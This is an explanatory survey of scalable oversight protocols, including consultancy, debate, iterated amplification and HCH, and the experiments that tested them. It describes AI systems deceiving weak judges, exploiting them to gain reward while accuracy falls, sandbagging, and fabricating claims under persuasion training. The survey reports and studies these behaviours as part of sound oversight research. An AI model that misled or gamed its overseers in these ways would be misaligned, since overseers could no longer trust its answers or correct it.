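# Iterated amplification, recursive reward modelling, market making and consultancy compared

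## What a scalable oversight protocol is

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than their supervisors. A scalable oversight protocol is a set of rules for doing so. If the rules work, a weaker overseer can get reliable answers or sound training rewards from a stronger AI system, called the agent. The overseer may be a person or a less capable model that people trust, and is usually called a judge if it only rules on an answer. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a page of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) research agenda, describes the aim as rewarding intended behaviour correctly even where humans cannot efficiently judge it. Some researchers at Google DeepMind prefer the name "amplified oversight", because "scalable" can also suggest checking very many outputs.

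Debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge, is the best-known protocol. Consultancy, iterated amplification, recursive reward modelling and market making are four others. The five differ in ways that affect whether an agent does better by telling the truth.

### Approval and correctness

The problem arises from how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, so that people need not rate every output. The reward model scores each new output, and the training algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes this as separating what a system should achieve, which the reward model learns from people,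 from how to achieve it, which the system learns by trial and error. People can train a system to do things they could not do themselves, provided that judging a result is easier than producing it.

That proviso fails for some of the tasks people most want help with. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples of work "beyond human scale", which a single person can neither do nor understand well enough to judge. Developers then fall back on a measurable stand-in, such as users' reported satisfaction. An agent that maximises this may learn to keep up false appearances or to manipulate users into giving high ratings. The same thing can happen with plain questions of fact. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point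 out that RLHF will train models to sound truthful rather than to be truthful if the people giving feedback cannot tell true outputs from false ones.

It is easy to confuse whether an output is correct, whether a human evaluator approves of it, and what score the reward model gives it. The reward model's score can diverge from the truth even in a simple video game. Leike and colleagues reproduce a run in which an agent was trained against a fixed reward model, and the predicted score kept climbing while the real game score collapsed. Fresh feedback can often fix a reward model that mispredicts its evaluators' judgments. Oversight protocols are for cases where the evaluators themselves are mistaken, which fresh feedback does not fix.

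Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure how far human approval diverges from correctness. They used RLHF to train small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then gave people three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program. Training raised the approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the set-up, but hardly increased the share of outputs that were correct.

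The experiment has a serious flaw, though. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, checked the code and found that in the story task the reward model saw a question, two answers and an argument, but not the story. The model being trained saw only a truncated story, which in more than 85% of cases was too short to settle the question. After they fixed both faults and switched to a newer model, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study, and they accept that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead. Even so, the original figures are poor evidence of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people.

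The repair is more informative than the original result. When Chandna and colleagues put the missing-story faults back and kept their other changes, accuracy did not fall but stayed close to chance, because almost nothing in training pushed it upwards. The reward model had no access to the facts because of a bug in one experiment, but a person overseeing a system that knows more than they do is normally in the same position.

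On at least one everyday task, fact-checking, human raters are already less accurate than an AI rater. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked paid raters to check the facts in 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. The raters agreed with the reference labels 75.1% of the time on average, compared with 87.7% for an AI rater with a search engine. But on the 280 sentences where the AI rater was least sure, the human majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI rater 60.5%. Someone therefore has to judge when to trust the people and when to trust the AI. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, describe a potential dependency trap in which people want AI systems to extend their reach where expert judgement is scarce or unreliable, but need that same judgement to know whether they can rely on the systems.

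### The parts of a protocol

Recchia and colleagues note that proposed protocols vary in how the systems interact and what information they can access. A description also has to include rewards, so a protocol is defined by who interacts with whom, what each party is rewarded for, and what the overseer can see.

Plain RLHF already fits this description. One agent earns reward when one evaluator approves its output. The evaluator sees the output and whatever they have time to look up, and nobody gains by pointing out a mistake. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) models this as a protocol called Propaganda, in which a judge reads a single argument for a single answer and reports how likely that answer is to be right.

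*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the rules of debate. Two agents receive the same question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge then decides which of them gave the most true, useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss. The protocol depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as something to test in each setting. They illustrate the protocol with a count of all the prime numbers up to a limit too large for any judge to recount. One agent, Alice, gives the total and also the total for the lower half of the range. If the overall figure is false, the figure for at least one half must be false too, and her opponent Bob says which half. Alice divides that half again and Bob picks again, until they disagree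 about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. The judge sees only one path through a very large argument, and that path is good evidence about the rest only if Bob is skilled enough to have attacked the weak point.

The other four protocols arrange the parties differently. In consultancy, which Michael and colleagues devised as a baseline for debate and as a worst case of RLHF, a single agent tries to convince a judge of one answer, and the judge may question the agent before deciding. In iterated amplification, which Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018, an overseer answers a hard question by asking copies of a model smaller questions, and the model then learns to give the resulting answer directly. In recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed the same year, people train agents on easier tasks, then use them to help evaluate the next agent's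 work. In market making, which Hubinger proposed in *AI safety via market making* (2020), one model predicts what the overseer will finally think, and a second is rewarded for producing arguments that move the prediction.

### Training reward or advice

Developers can run a protocol during training, so that the overseer's verdict becomes the reward and honesty becomes the agent's best policy. Someone can also run it when making a decision, to find out whether to believe a particular answer. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues draw this distinction for scalable oversight in general, and debate has served as an example of both uses. Irving and colleagues mainly had training in mind, since agents that have learned to debate well need only state their answers, without debating. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) presents debate as a way to get advice safely from highly capable AI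 systems.

What counts as success depends on the use. A person taking advice cares whether they end up with the right answer. For training, what matters is whether the agent scores higher by defending the true answer than by defending the false one, a gap that Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call the agent score difference. Many experiments have existing models argue, without training them, and count how often the judge is right. This is a reasonable test of advice but only indirect evidence about training. An agent in training also gets many attempts to find whatever fools the judge.

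*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) surveys recent attempts to train with debate and reports mixed results. Wells and colleagues (2026) used a weaker model as the judge and got better accuracy in mathematical reasoning, but their debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that debate training led to less reward hacking (scoring through loopholes in the reward) than standard training on feedback from an AI evaluator.

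### Knowing more and reasoning better

An overseer can be weaker than the agent because the agent has seen material that the overseer has not (information asymmetry), or because the agent reasons better about material both have seen (capability asymmetry). Information asymmetry is much easier to create in an experiment. Michael and colleagues let debaters read a science-fiction story of some 28,000 characters, but showed the judge only the question, the arguments and short excerpts that the debaters chose to reveal. Software highlighted genuine quotations so that the judge could rely on them, and the debaters could gradually close the information gap. Highlighting cannot close a capability gap in the same way, because it does not help the judge follow a step of reasoning that is too difficult for them.

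Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* that information asymmetry is a poor proxy for capability asymmetry, and that even a knowledgeable judge can fall for a sophisticated lie once the reasoning goes beyond what the judge can follow. They had weaker models judge stronger ones on three sets of expert-level questions. After a standard debate, the judges were right 49.2% of the time, close to chance for two answers. Accuracy rose to 62.1% with a cooperative version, in which the agents look for the point on which they really differ and may change their positions. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the agents generally follow instructions and reason in good faith, which is a large assumption because an overseer who could rely on it would have much less need of a protocol.

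Carro and colleagues also tested a gap in capability. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known technologies, and the judges were people without expertise and other models that score lower on standard benchmarks. Reading a debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. The model judges did not improve consistently. GPT-5.2 went from about 85% to 90%, and Claude Sonnet 4 went from about 85% to 79%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Differences in capability and knowledge are hard to separate fully in a design like this, because the debaters bring facts about the technology to the argument as well as skill. That may be part of why the human judges, who knew least, gained most.

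Unequal access to tools can also create a gap between agents and judge. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues gave both the same school mathematics problems, with nothing hidden from the judge, but let only the agents use a calculator.

### A sum of eight numbers

A simple addition problem can also be followed through every protocol. Suppose an overseer wants the sum of 3, 8, 2, 7, 5, 1, 9 and 6 but can add only two numbers at a time. The agent can add the whole list at once. Both can see all eight numbers, so there is no information asymmetry. The true sum is 41, and a dishonest agent says 43. Both figures are odd, so checking whether the sum should be odd or even does not expose the lie. A comment under Hubinger's post uses a similar puzzle, in which each argument may mention only two numbers, to compare market making with debate.

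The overseer could reach the correct total of 41 unaided with seven additions, but this short list stands in for one too long for anyone to finish. The important things to compare are therefore how many additions a protocol requires of the overseer and which partial sums the overseer has to take on trust. Under plain RLHF, an overseer with time for only one addition might confirm that 3 and 8 make 11. That check doesn't test the agent's total, so an agent that answers 43 confidently enough can still get the reward.

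## Consultancy: one strong model advises a weaker judge

Consultancy is plain RLHF except that the judge can question the agent, called the consultant, before deciding whether to believe it. Most chatbot users are in a position similar to the judge's. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a user typically reviews one model's answer.

### How a consultation runs

Michael and colleagues wrote the rules that later experiments adapt. The judge gets a question with two possible answers, one right and one wrong, and the consultant must defend one of them, with an even chance of either. The judge writes down how likely each answer seems. The consultant then makes its case in up to 1,500 characters, of which up to 500 may be verified quotations from a story the judge has not read. The judge replies with questions or objections and a new estimate. They alternate until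 the judge decides to stop, and the judge's last estimate is the verdict.

A judge who chooses to continue t times and ends with probability p on the right answer scores log₂ p − 0.05t, so stopping immediately at 50% scores −1. The consultant scores log₂ q, where q is the judge's final probability for the answer the consultant defended. This score doesn't directly depend on whether that answer is right, so telling the truth raises it only if the truth is easier to make the judge believe.

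Researchers call this version assigned consultancy because the consultant doesn't choose which answer to defend. In one prompt from *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025), the consultant is told that it does not matter whether its answer is correct. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses the answer. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), the model is given a description of the judge and chooses which of two stances to defend, after which it may not change sides. Either kind of consultant may be an existing instruction-following model or one that researchers have trained on the judge's verdicts. In double consultancy, two consultants defend opposite answers to the same judge but never see each other's arguments, so neither can reply.

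### The consultant chooses what the judge checks

In the earlier example of summing 3, 8, 2, 7, 5, 1, 9 and 6, a consultant might have to defend 43 when the true total is 41. Any working that ends in 43 has at least one false step among its seven additions, and the consultant chooses where to put it. It might claim that 9 and 6 make 17 and get everything else right. It then invites the judge to check that 3 and 8 make 11, that 2 and 7 make 9, and that the first four numbers therefore make 20. These checks all succeed, but a consultant defending 41 could have offered the same ones, so the judge can't tell from them whether this consultant is defending the true total.

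A judge with time for one addition does better to demand the whole working and check a step at random, which gives a 1 in 7 chance of finding the bad step, 9 + 6. If the chosen step is correct, the probability that the consultant is honest rises from 50% to about 54%. With a list of a thousand numbers, the probability would hardly change. In a debate, the opponent would point to 9 + 6 and the judge could settle the matter with one addition, but in a consultation the judge has to find the bad step alone while the consultant tries to draw attention away from it.

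### Assigned consultants in experiments

Michael and colleagues had 19 people, most of them experienced competitive debaters, serve as judges and as experts who had read the story. Judges were right in 74% of the 96 consultations with a human consultant and 84% of the 154 debates between humans. Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time.

Consultants quoted about 400 characters of new text per round, somewhat more than the two debaters combined, but they quoted the wrong parts. In 52% of the mistaken verdicts, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, whereas in a debate the opponent can quote it. Consultations also took longer, averaging four rounds against 2.7 for debates. The judges' average score was −1.24, which is worse than they would have got by answering 50% at the start.

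GPT-4 was much worse than human consultants at deceiving judges. Judges who consulted it were right 80% of the time, and they did better when it was defending the wrong answer (87%) than the right one (74%), perhaps because they could spot its clumsy lies but could not be sure when it was honest. Consultancy therefore looked safer with the weaker consultant. The comparison between people and GPT-4 is rough, because Michael and colleagues added the consultancies and the AI debaters partway through seven months of data collection, and the mix of participants changed over that time.

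Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested more directly whether better consultants lead to worse judgements. They used the same kind of hidden story, with models as the consultants, and ran every question twice so that the consultant defended each answer once. To make a consultant more persuasive, they used best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N versions of its argument and a second model that has not seen the story picks the version most likely to convince the judge. With N at 16, a GPT-4-Turbo judge was right 54% of the time after a consultation and 76% after a debate, compared with 48% without any help. Human judges were right 78% of the time after a consultation and 88% after a debate, compared with 60% without any help.

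As N went up, judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultations. Khan and colleagues suggest that RLHF had already made the models good at arguing for correct answers and poor at arguing for incorrect ones, which left more room to improve at the latter. Questioning helped somewhat, as consultants with the wrong answer became less persuasive when consultations ran for more rounds. But as in the earlier study, the human judges' most common mistake was failing to get the crucial quotations out of a dishonest consultant.

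Best-of-N selects among a model's existing outputs, whereas training changes the model. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, to act as debater and as consultant. At each turn the model wrote two alternative speeches. The judge's confidence at the end of the exchange determined each speech's score, and training made the higher-scoring speech more likely. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which they had first trained on human verdicts because the ordinary version sided with the consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time.

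Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Consultancy training left the judge no more accurate, although the consultant persuaded it in about half of sessions, up from 36%. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as before, while the trained consultants quoted 70% less, a drop that was only barely statistically significant. In the consultants' second speeches, 98% of the quoted material repeated their first. Their success also transferred poorly to a different judge, GPT-4o, which suggests that they had learned the quirks of the judge they trained against. However, the judge in this experiment could not ask questions, which is the only scrutiny that consultancy adds to RLHF.

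A much stronger consultant did not measurably improve accuracy. When Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 advise people about little-known technologies, 51% of answers were correct before the consultation and 49% after, a difference that chance could easily explain.

### What a win over consultancy proves

Debate beats assigned consultancy in most of these experiments, but this is weaker evidence for debate than it seems. Some of debate's advantage may come just from the judge hearing arguments for both answers, whereas a consultant argues for only one.

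Arnesen and colleagues separated these effects by varying how the judge heard the same trained consultants. The judge was 68% accurate after an ordinary consultation. Ensembled consultancy, which runs a separate consultation for each answer and averages the judge's two verdicts, raised accuracy to 72%. Double consultancy, in which the judge reads both cases together, gave 75%, and full debate gave 77%. Debate therefore led ordinary consultancy by 9 points, 7 of which came without either side answering the other. Even the last 2 points may not be due to rebuttal, because the debaters had trained against opponents and the consultants had not. Judges were just as accurate after one-round debates, which allow no rebuttal, as after two-round debates.

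Random assignment also limits a judge who always accepts the consultant's answer to 50% accuracy, however good the model is. In ordinary use, the model chooses its own answer, so a user who always accepts the answers of a model that is right 90% of the time will also be right 90% of the time. That is better than the 84% that human judges achieved in the debates of Michael and colleagues. A protocol can therefore beat assigned consultancy by a wide margin and still be less accurate than accepting the model's answers.

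One of the researchers behind the 50/50 design defended it in a comment under *Open consultancy*, a post by Fabien Roger. The researcher explained that the aim was to measure how much a judge can learn from an exchange, which is easier to see when everyone starts from an even chance. If the model is already right 90% of the time, a judge can reach 90% accuracy without supervising anything. The researcher did not think anyone should settle real questions using a consultant with randomly assigned answers. This is a reasonable defence of the measurement, but it also means that figures from assigned consultancy are weak evidence of how well a single adviser could do under better rules.

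### Letting the consultant choose its answer

In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) proposed better rules. The consultant is trained to pick a side and argue for it, and its reward is the judge's stated probability that the side is correct. After training, the consultant is asked to pick a side, and its choice is accepted. The judge is needed only during training, to make honesty rewarding.

The argument is meant to hold even for a scheming consultant, one that pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate. On any question, a consultant that seeks reward will argue for whichever answer the judge would believe more strongly after hearing the best possible case for it, provided the consultant knows how convincing each case would be. If the true answer has the more convincing case, lying earns less reward, so training will push the consultant towards the truth regardless of its own aims.

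In the addition example, suppose the judge considers both answers equally likely at the start, demands the full working and tests one step at random. A consultant who argues for 41 always passes, and the judge ends up 54% confident in that answer. A consultant who argues for 43 also gets 54% six times out of seven, but is caught one time in seven and gets nothing, for an average of 46%. Even this weak scrutiny rewards the truth more. For this to work, the judge must keep scoring each case as though a coin toss had decided which answer the consultant argues for. If the judge noticed that the consultant usually tells the truth, and so believed whatever it argued for, it would reward true and false answers equally and the training signal would vanish.

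Roger also argues that an open consultant can sometimes do better than debate. Suppose true cases are slightly more convincing on average, but the judge's reactions vary widely and unpredictably from case to case. If the average advantage is a fifth of the size of the typical variation, a judge comparing two cases side by side will choose the true one only about 56% of the time. An open consultant can't predict the variation, so its best policy is to argue for the side that is more convincing on average, which means it tells the truth every time. It can also work out a problem before choosing an answer. It could add up the eight numbers and defend the total it reached, whereas a consultant assigned to argue for 43 gains nothing from doing the sum properly.

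Akbir Khan, who led the persuasion experiments, disagreed in a comment under the same post. He saw no reason to assume that true cases are more convincing in a consultation. He said he could write plausible arguments both that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational, and a non-expert who read only one of them might well accept it. In a debate the judge has to choose between the two, and Khan thinks this comparison is much of what helps the judge. How convincing an argument is therefore depends on the protocol, and it is a mistake to apply a figure from debate to consultancy. Where the false case is more convincing, he prefers random assignment, because a scheming consultant with a free choice would sandbag (perform badly on purpose) at every opportunity.

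The table compares the possible cases to clarify the disagreement. It assumes that the open consultant maximises its reward and that people accept its choice.

| | True case more convincing | Both equally convincing | False case more convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open consultant | Always right | Consultant can lie at no cost | Always wrong |
| Assigned consultant, judge believes every case | Right half the time | Right half the time | Right half the time |
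| Assigned consultant, judge believes only the more convincing case | Always right | Does not arise | Always wrong |

Khan is right that the coin toss protects a gullible judge from being wrong every time. Roger replies that this protection comes entirely from the coin, so anyone who knew they were in that position should toss one themselves instead of consulting the AI. The post now says that open consultancy is "usually" more effective than the assigned kind, where it originally said "always", and Roger accepted that debate would probably work better for very capable systems, since replies to arguments often matter. But he maintained that people should be able to tell which kinds of question they have no useful judgement on. That seems plausible when a judge feels lost, but much less so when the judge feels confident and is wrong.

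In the middle column, the honest consultant's advantage shrinks from about 8 percentage points to 0.05 when there are a thousand numbers and one random check. If the consultant chooses which step the judge checks, the advantage is zero and a schemer can lie without penalty. Sandbagging can also happen during training. Training reinforces only the arguments a model tries, so a model that never makes a good case for the true answer never earns the reward for it. Roger lists this as one way his scheme could fail and notes that debate has the same weakness.

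### Does the truth convince better?

The assigned experiments give some evidence about Roger's main premise. If judges accept true cases at rate T and false cases at rate F, and each comes up equally often, their accuracy is ½T + ½(1 − F), so T − F = 2 × accuracy − 1. T − F is also the agent score difference for a consultant who earns one point whenever the judge sides with it.

| Experiment | Judge | Accuracy | Advantage of the true case (T − F) |
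|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human consultants | People | 74% | 48 points |
| Khan and colleagues | People | 78% | 56 points |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 54% | 8 points |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Trained GPT-4-Turbo | 68% | 36 points |
| Carro and colleagues | People | 49% | −2 points |

Where the judge could see verified quotations from a story, the true answer had an advantage, sometimes a large one. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, which had no verified quotations and a far more capable consultant, it had none. The experiments differ in too many other ways to attribute the contrast to the quotations alone, but when Khan and colleagues removed the quotations in their own set-up and left only the arguments, judges became less accurate.

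Roger's argument also needs more than an average advantage for honesty, because an open consultant chooses which answer to defend on each question. If false cases are more convincing on one question in five, a consultant that can identify those questions will lie on them, even though honesty is more convincing on average. Roger thinks current models are bad at identifying them, and that the poor results of assigned consultancy mostly reflect noise in the judges. One result from Khan and colleagues counts against the noise explanation. Asking the judge for several verdicts on each transcript and taking the majority raised accuracy by 4 points in debates but slightly lowered it in consultations. If the judge had been wavering at random, voting should have helped. The noise could still come from another source, such as which arguments happen to appeal to a particular judge, and voting would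 not remove that.

Only training an open consultant can settle this, as Roger said in a comment on the 2024 post *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, which covers another set of debate experiments. The test he most wanted was to train a consultant to be as convincing as possible, let it choose its side, and see whether it learns to argue for things it believes are false.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, came close to running it. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model replaces the human evaluator. In their comparison condition, a single player, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, wrote a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem and committed to an answer. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read the solution and voted eight times on whether the answer was correct.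 The player's reward was the share of favourable votes. The player was in effect an open consultant, although the judge asked no questions.

At first Roger's prediction held. The model started at slightly under 66% accuracy and climbed to about 73% with no reward except the judge's approval. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, as the model found wrong solutions that the judge would accept. Accuracy began to fall sooner when Kenton and colleagues made the judge weaker. They knew when accuracy peaked only because they had the correct answers, and someone overseeing a model on questions without known answers would not know when to stop training. The result does not show whether the model believed its wrong answers, so it may have learned to lie or merely learned to produce whatever the judge liked.

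They also tried instructing the model to act misaligned. Training on the judge's approval still raised its accuracy, which supports Roger's claim that reward can overcome a consultant's other inclinations. But a model prompted to act misaligned is a poor substitute for one with hostile aims of its own. With a still weaker judge, the model also very quickly learned to exploit the judge.

Persuasion training outside oversight research gives less reason for optimism. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers trained small models, rewarding them only for how far they shifted a listener's belief. With a stubborn listener, one model's average shift rose from 0.49 to 0.86. In an evaluation built on cases from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, the number of fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. The listener's scepticism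 did not keep the models honest, since they used false information more often when trained against the stubborn listener than against a neutral one. These listeners could not punish fabrications they failed to recognise, and an oversight judge who cannot check claims has the same problem.

Roger acknowledges a further limit of his proposal, which is that open consultancy can at best reveal what the model believes. A consultant that is sincerely mistaken will argue for its mistake, and because the scheme ends with people accepting the consultant's choice, nobody would catch the error. For cases where the model does know the answer, he has suggested a sharper version of the test. It rewards the consultant for being convincing and adds a tiny bonus for being wrong. If the consultant still tells the truth, the pull towards honesty must be stronger than the bonus, and the earlier good results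 were not just luck.

### Two consultants who can change their minds

A second consultant could catch the first one's honest mistakes if the two can talk and neither has to win. Jiang and colleagues built their cooperative protocol on this idea. Two different models answer a question independently. If they disagree, they exchange arguments until they agree or five turns have passed, and the judge then reads the exchange and gives a final answer.

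They tested it on 620 questions where exactly one of the two consultants had started with the right answer. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and the small open model Gemma 3 4B, got about 20% right without help. Double consultancy, in which each consultant argued separately for the answer it had actually reached, raised this to 57%, compared with 49% for standard debate and 62% for the cooperative protocol. Always believing the better consultant of each pair would have been right 65% of the time, more than any of the protocols, but an overseer would need a way to know which consultant that was.

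Nearly all the cooperative exchanges ended in agreement, and GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases, so the consultants were effectively making the decision. This works well when the correct consultant persuades the mistaken one, but the reverse can also happen, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions across many subjects, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 fell into this trap often enough that judges were right only about 38% of the time. Judges were right about 57% of the time when the same two models advised them separately.

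## Iterated amplification: answering hard questions through smaller ones

In iterated amplification, the overseer writes the questions, whereas in consultancy the consultant chooses which claims to show the judge. Copies of the model answer the overseer's questions one at a time, and no copy is assigned a position to defend.

### The training loop

Training can begin with a model that answers at random and an overseer who can handle only easy questions. In the version that Christiano and colleagues built, the overseer takes a question, asks a copy of the model a helpful sub-question, reads the reply and decides what to ask next. After a fixed number of sub-questions, the overseer combines the replies into an answer. The overseer and the copies together make up the amplified overseer. Developers then train the model to give the amplified overseer's answer directly, without sub-questions, a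 step called distillation. In the next round, the overseer consults copies of the improved model and can answer slightly harder questions, and the model learns those answers too.

The overseer in the addition example can add only two numbers at a time. The copies of the model can't help at first, but the overseer can add pairs without them, so the model learns from the overseer that 3 + 8 = 11, 2 + 7 = 9, 5 + 1 = 6 and 9 + 6 = 15. For a list of four numbers, the overseer asks one copy for 3 + 8 and another for 2 + 7, then adds their answers to get 20. The other four numbers give 6 and 15, which add up to 21. Once the model can add four numbers at once, the overseer asks for the sum of each half of the full list, gets 20 and 21, and adds them to get 41. The model then learns to answer 41 directly.

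The overseer does only one addition per question, and each round doubles the length of list that the model can handle, so ten rounds would reach 1,024 numbers. But the overseer has to accept the subtotals, 20 and 21, without adding up the halves.

The overseer can ask for "the sum of the first half" without seeing the list. Christiano and colleagues suggest using this approach for material too long for a person to read, such as a hundred-page design document. The overseer keeps splitting the question until each piece depends on one small part of the text. To save the overseer's time, they also train a second model to predict which sub-questions the overseer would ask and how the overseer would combine the replies. This predictor then produces the training examples for the main model. It needs far fewer human demonstrations than the main model would, because it only has to learn how to split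 and combine.

The sub-questions serve only to produce training examples. Each round splits questions only one level deep, and the finished model may add up the list without splitting it in half. Christiano and colleagues consider this an advantage because solving the parts of a problem separately can be much less efficient than solving it as a whole.

### The training target and HCH

Call the model M and the overseer H, and write H(q, M) for the answer that H gives to question q after consulting copies of M. Training by imitation brings M's own answer, M(q), as close as possible to H(q, M). One way is to minimise −log p(a | q), where a is the amplified overseer's answer and p is the probability that M gives to it. The target moves during training, because a better M also makes H(q, M) better. Training can settle only when the model gives the same answers as an overseer who consults it:

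M*(q) = H(q, M*) for every question q.

Repeatedly replacing M* on the right with the whole right-hand side gives H consulting H, who consults H, and so on. Christiano calls this limit HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". It is an imaginary tree of people, each of whom can pass sub-questions to the people below. For the list of eight numbers, the tree needs seven people, who each do one addition. Four add the original pairs, two add the results, and one adds 20 and 21.

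The equation describes an ideal. Hubinger (2020) notes in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that reaching HCH would take unlimited data, an infinitely large model and endless training. The equation also determines the answers only if sub-questions eventually reach something a person can answer alone and don't lead back to the original question. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* distinguishes weak HCH, in which people exchange ordinary messages, from strong HCH, in which a message can also point to stored text of any length, so the tree can in theory solve harder problems.

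### Copying the overseer or pleasing the overseer

Imitation training does not reward M for being convincing. The amplified overseer reaches an answer independently, and the training program measures how far M's answer is from it. If the overseer's answer is 41 and M's is 43, no supporting argument can reduce the penalty. The copies that supplied 20 and 21 were not rewarded for the overseer's reaction either, since they had been trained only to reproduce earlier answers.

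Hubinger points out, however, that a model looking beyond the current question might give the overseer simpler and less useful replies, because an overseer with less to work with is easier to predict. Ordinary supervised training doesn't directly reward this, since it treats the recorded answers as fixed. But ruling it out completely requires per-step myopia, meaning that the model optimizes only for matching the target for the current question.

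In what Hubinger calls approval-based amplification, the overseer reads M's answer, consults copies of M about it, and rates it. Training then maximises the rating. One advantage is that judging an answer is usually easier than producing one. M can also produce ideas that no person in the tree would have had, and it doesn't have to copy an overseer who, with enough help, has become more capable than M could ever be.

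However, M's reward now depends on what the overseer believes after reading the answer, as the consultant's does in consultancy. Suppose M answers 43 and shows working that wrongly adds 9 and 6 to get 17. An overseer who asks the copies for the two halves may get 20 and 21, which add up to 41, and reject the answer. But an overseer who asks the copies whether the working looks right is relying on models that were also rewarded for replies overseers liked, whether or not those replies were true.

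The limit of this process is generally a tree in which models trained to win approval sit between the people, not HCH. Hubinger thinks it would be quite difficult to guarantee that such a tree is safe. Myopia doesn't help, because a model that cares only about the current rating still has a reason to fool the person giving it.

The overseer could recover HCH by first writing an answer and then rating M's answer by how close it is to their own. This loses the main advantage of approval, which is that the overseer doesn't have to produce an answer. M may also still have some incentive to persuade, because the overseer reads M's answer before deciding how close it is.

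Christiano and colleagues used imitation in their experiments, but they suspected that many important applications would instead involve learning a reward from the amplified overseer and training the model to maximise it. The model they tested therefore had less incentive to persuade the overseer than a model trained to maximise that reward would have.

### Five algorithmic tasks

The 2018 experiments used a hand-written program in place of a human overseer. For each question, the model received a large set of facts, such as the links between 64 points in a network. The program received only the question, but it could look up single facts without error and split the question into smaller ones.

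| Task | Question | How the program splits it | Times the program was consulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after up to 63 repeats of the same shuffle? | Follow the item through half the repeats, then through the other half | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined by other variables? | Look up the definition, then find the values of the variables in it | 6,000 |
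| Union find | Which label belongs to the group that contains this point? | Find a point on the way to the label, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps separate two points? | Find the first point on the path, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do the values add up to for all six-digit binary codes that fit a pattern? | Set the first open digit to 0, then to 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |

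Wildcard search closely resembles the addition example, but uses a pattern instead of a list. In every task, training began with problems of size 8 and moved towards size 64, getting harder each time the model could predict at least 85% of its training answers.

Christiano and colleagues compared amplification with ordinary supervised learning, in which the model trains on the correct answers. Amplification solved all five tasks and was at worst modestly slower, although it used about twice as much computation per question. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question into smaller ones and combine the answers. If humans had to provide these examples, the difference would determine whether training was affordable.

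The experiments show that the loop can work even though its target keeps changing and nobody supplies the final answers. But the program split every question flawlessly, and Christiano and colleagues say plainly that their results don't show whether people can split interesting real-world questions.

### Ought's experiments with people

The research organisation Ought tried to find out whether people could solve complex intellectual tasks by dividing them into small tasks that make sense on their own, an idea it called factored cognition. Someone working on one piece of a physics problem, for instance, wouldn't need to know that it came from a physics problem.

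In late 2018, 103 programmers took part in a relay that Goldhaber and Evans describe in *Solving math problems by relay*. Each player worked on a mathematical programming problem for ten minutes, then handed the notes and code to someone who had never seen the problem. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The players spent a total of 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four. On one problem, a one-line bug was still there after 41 players, because nobody could understand the program well enough in ten minutes to find it.

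One player recalled sometimes spending the full ten minutes reading what others had tried. The same player made the most progress when a predecessor had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which needed no knowledge of the wider problem. Splitting the problem helped when somebody had already done it well, but working out how to split it was too big a job for ten minutes.

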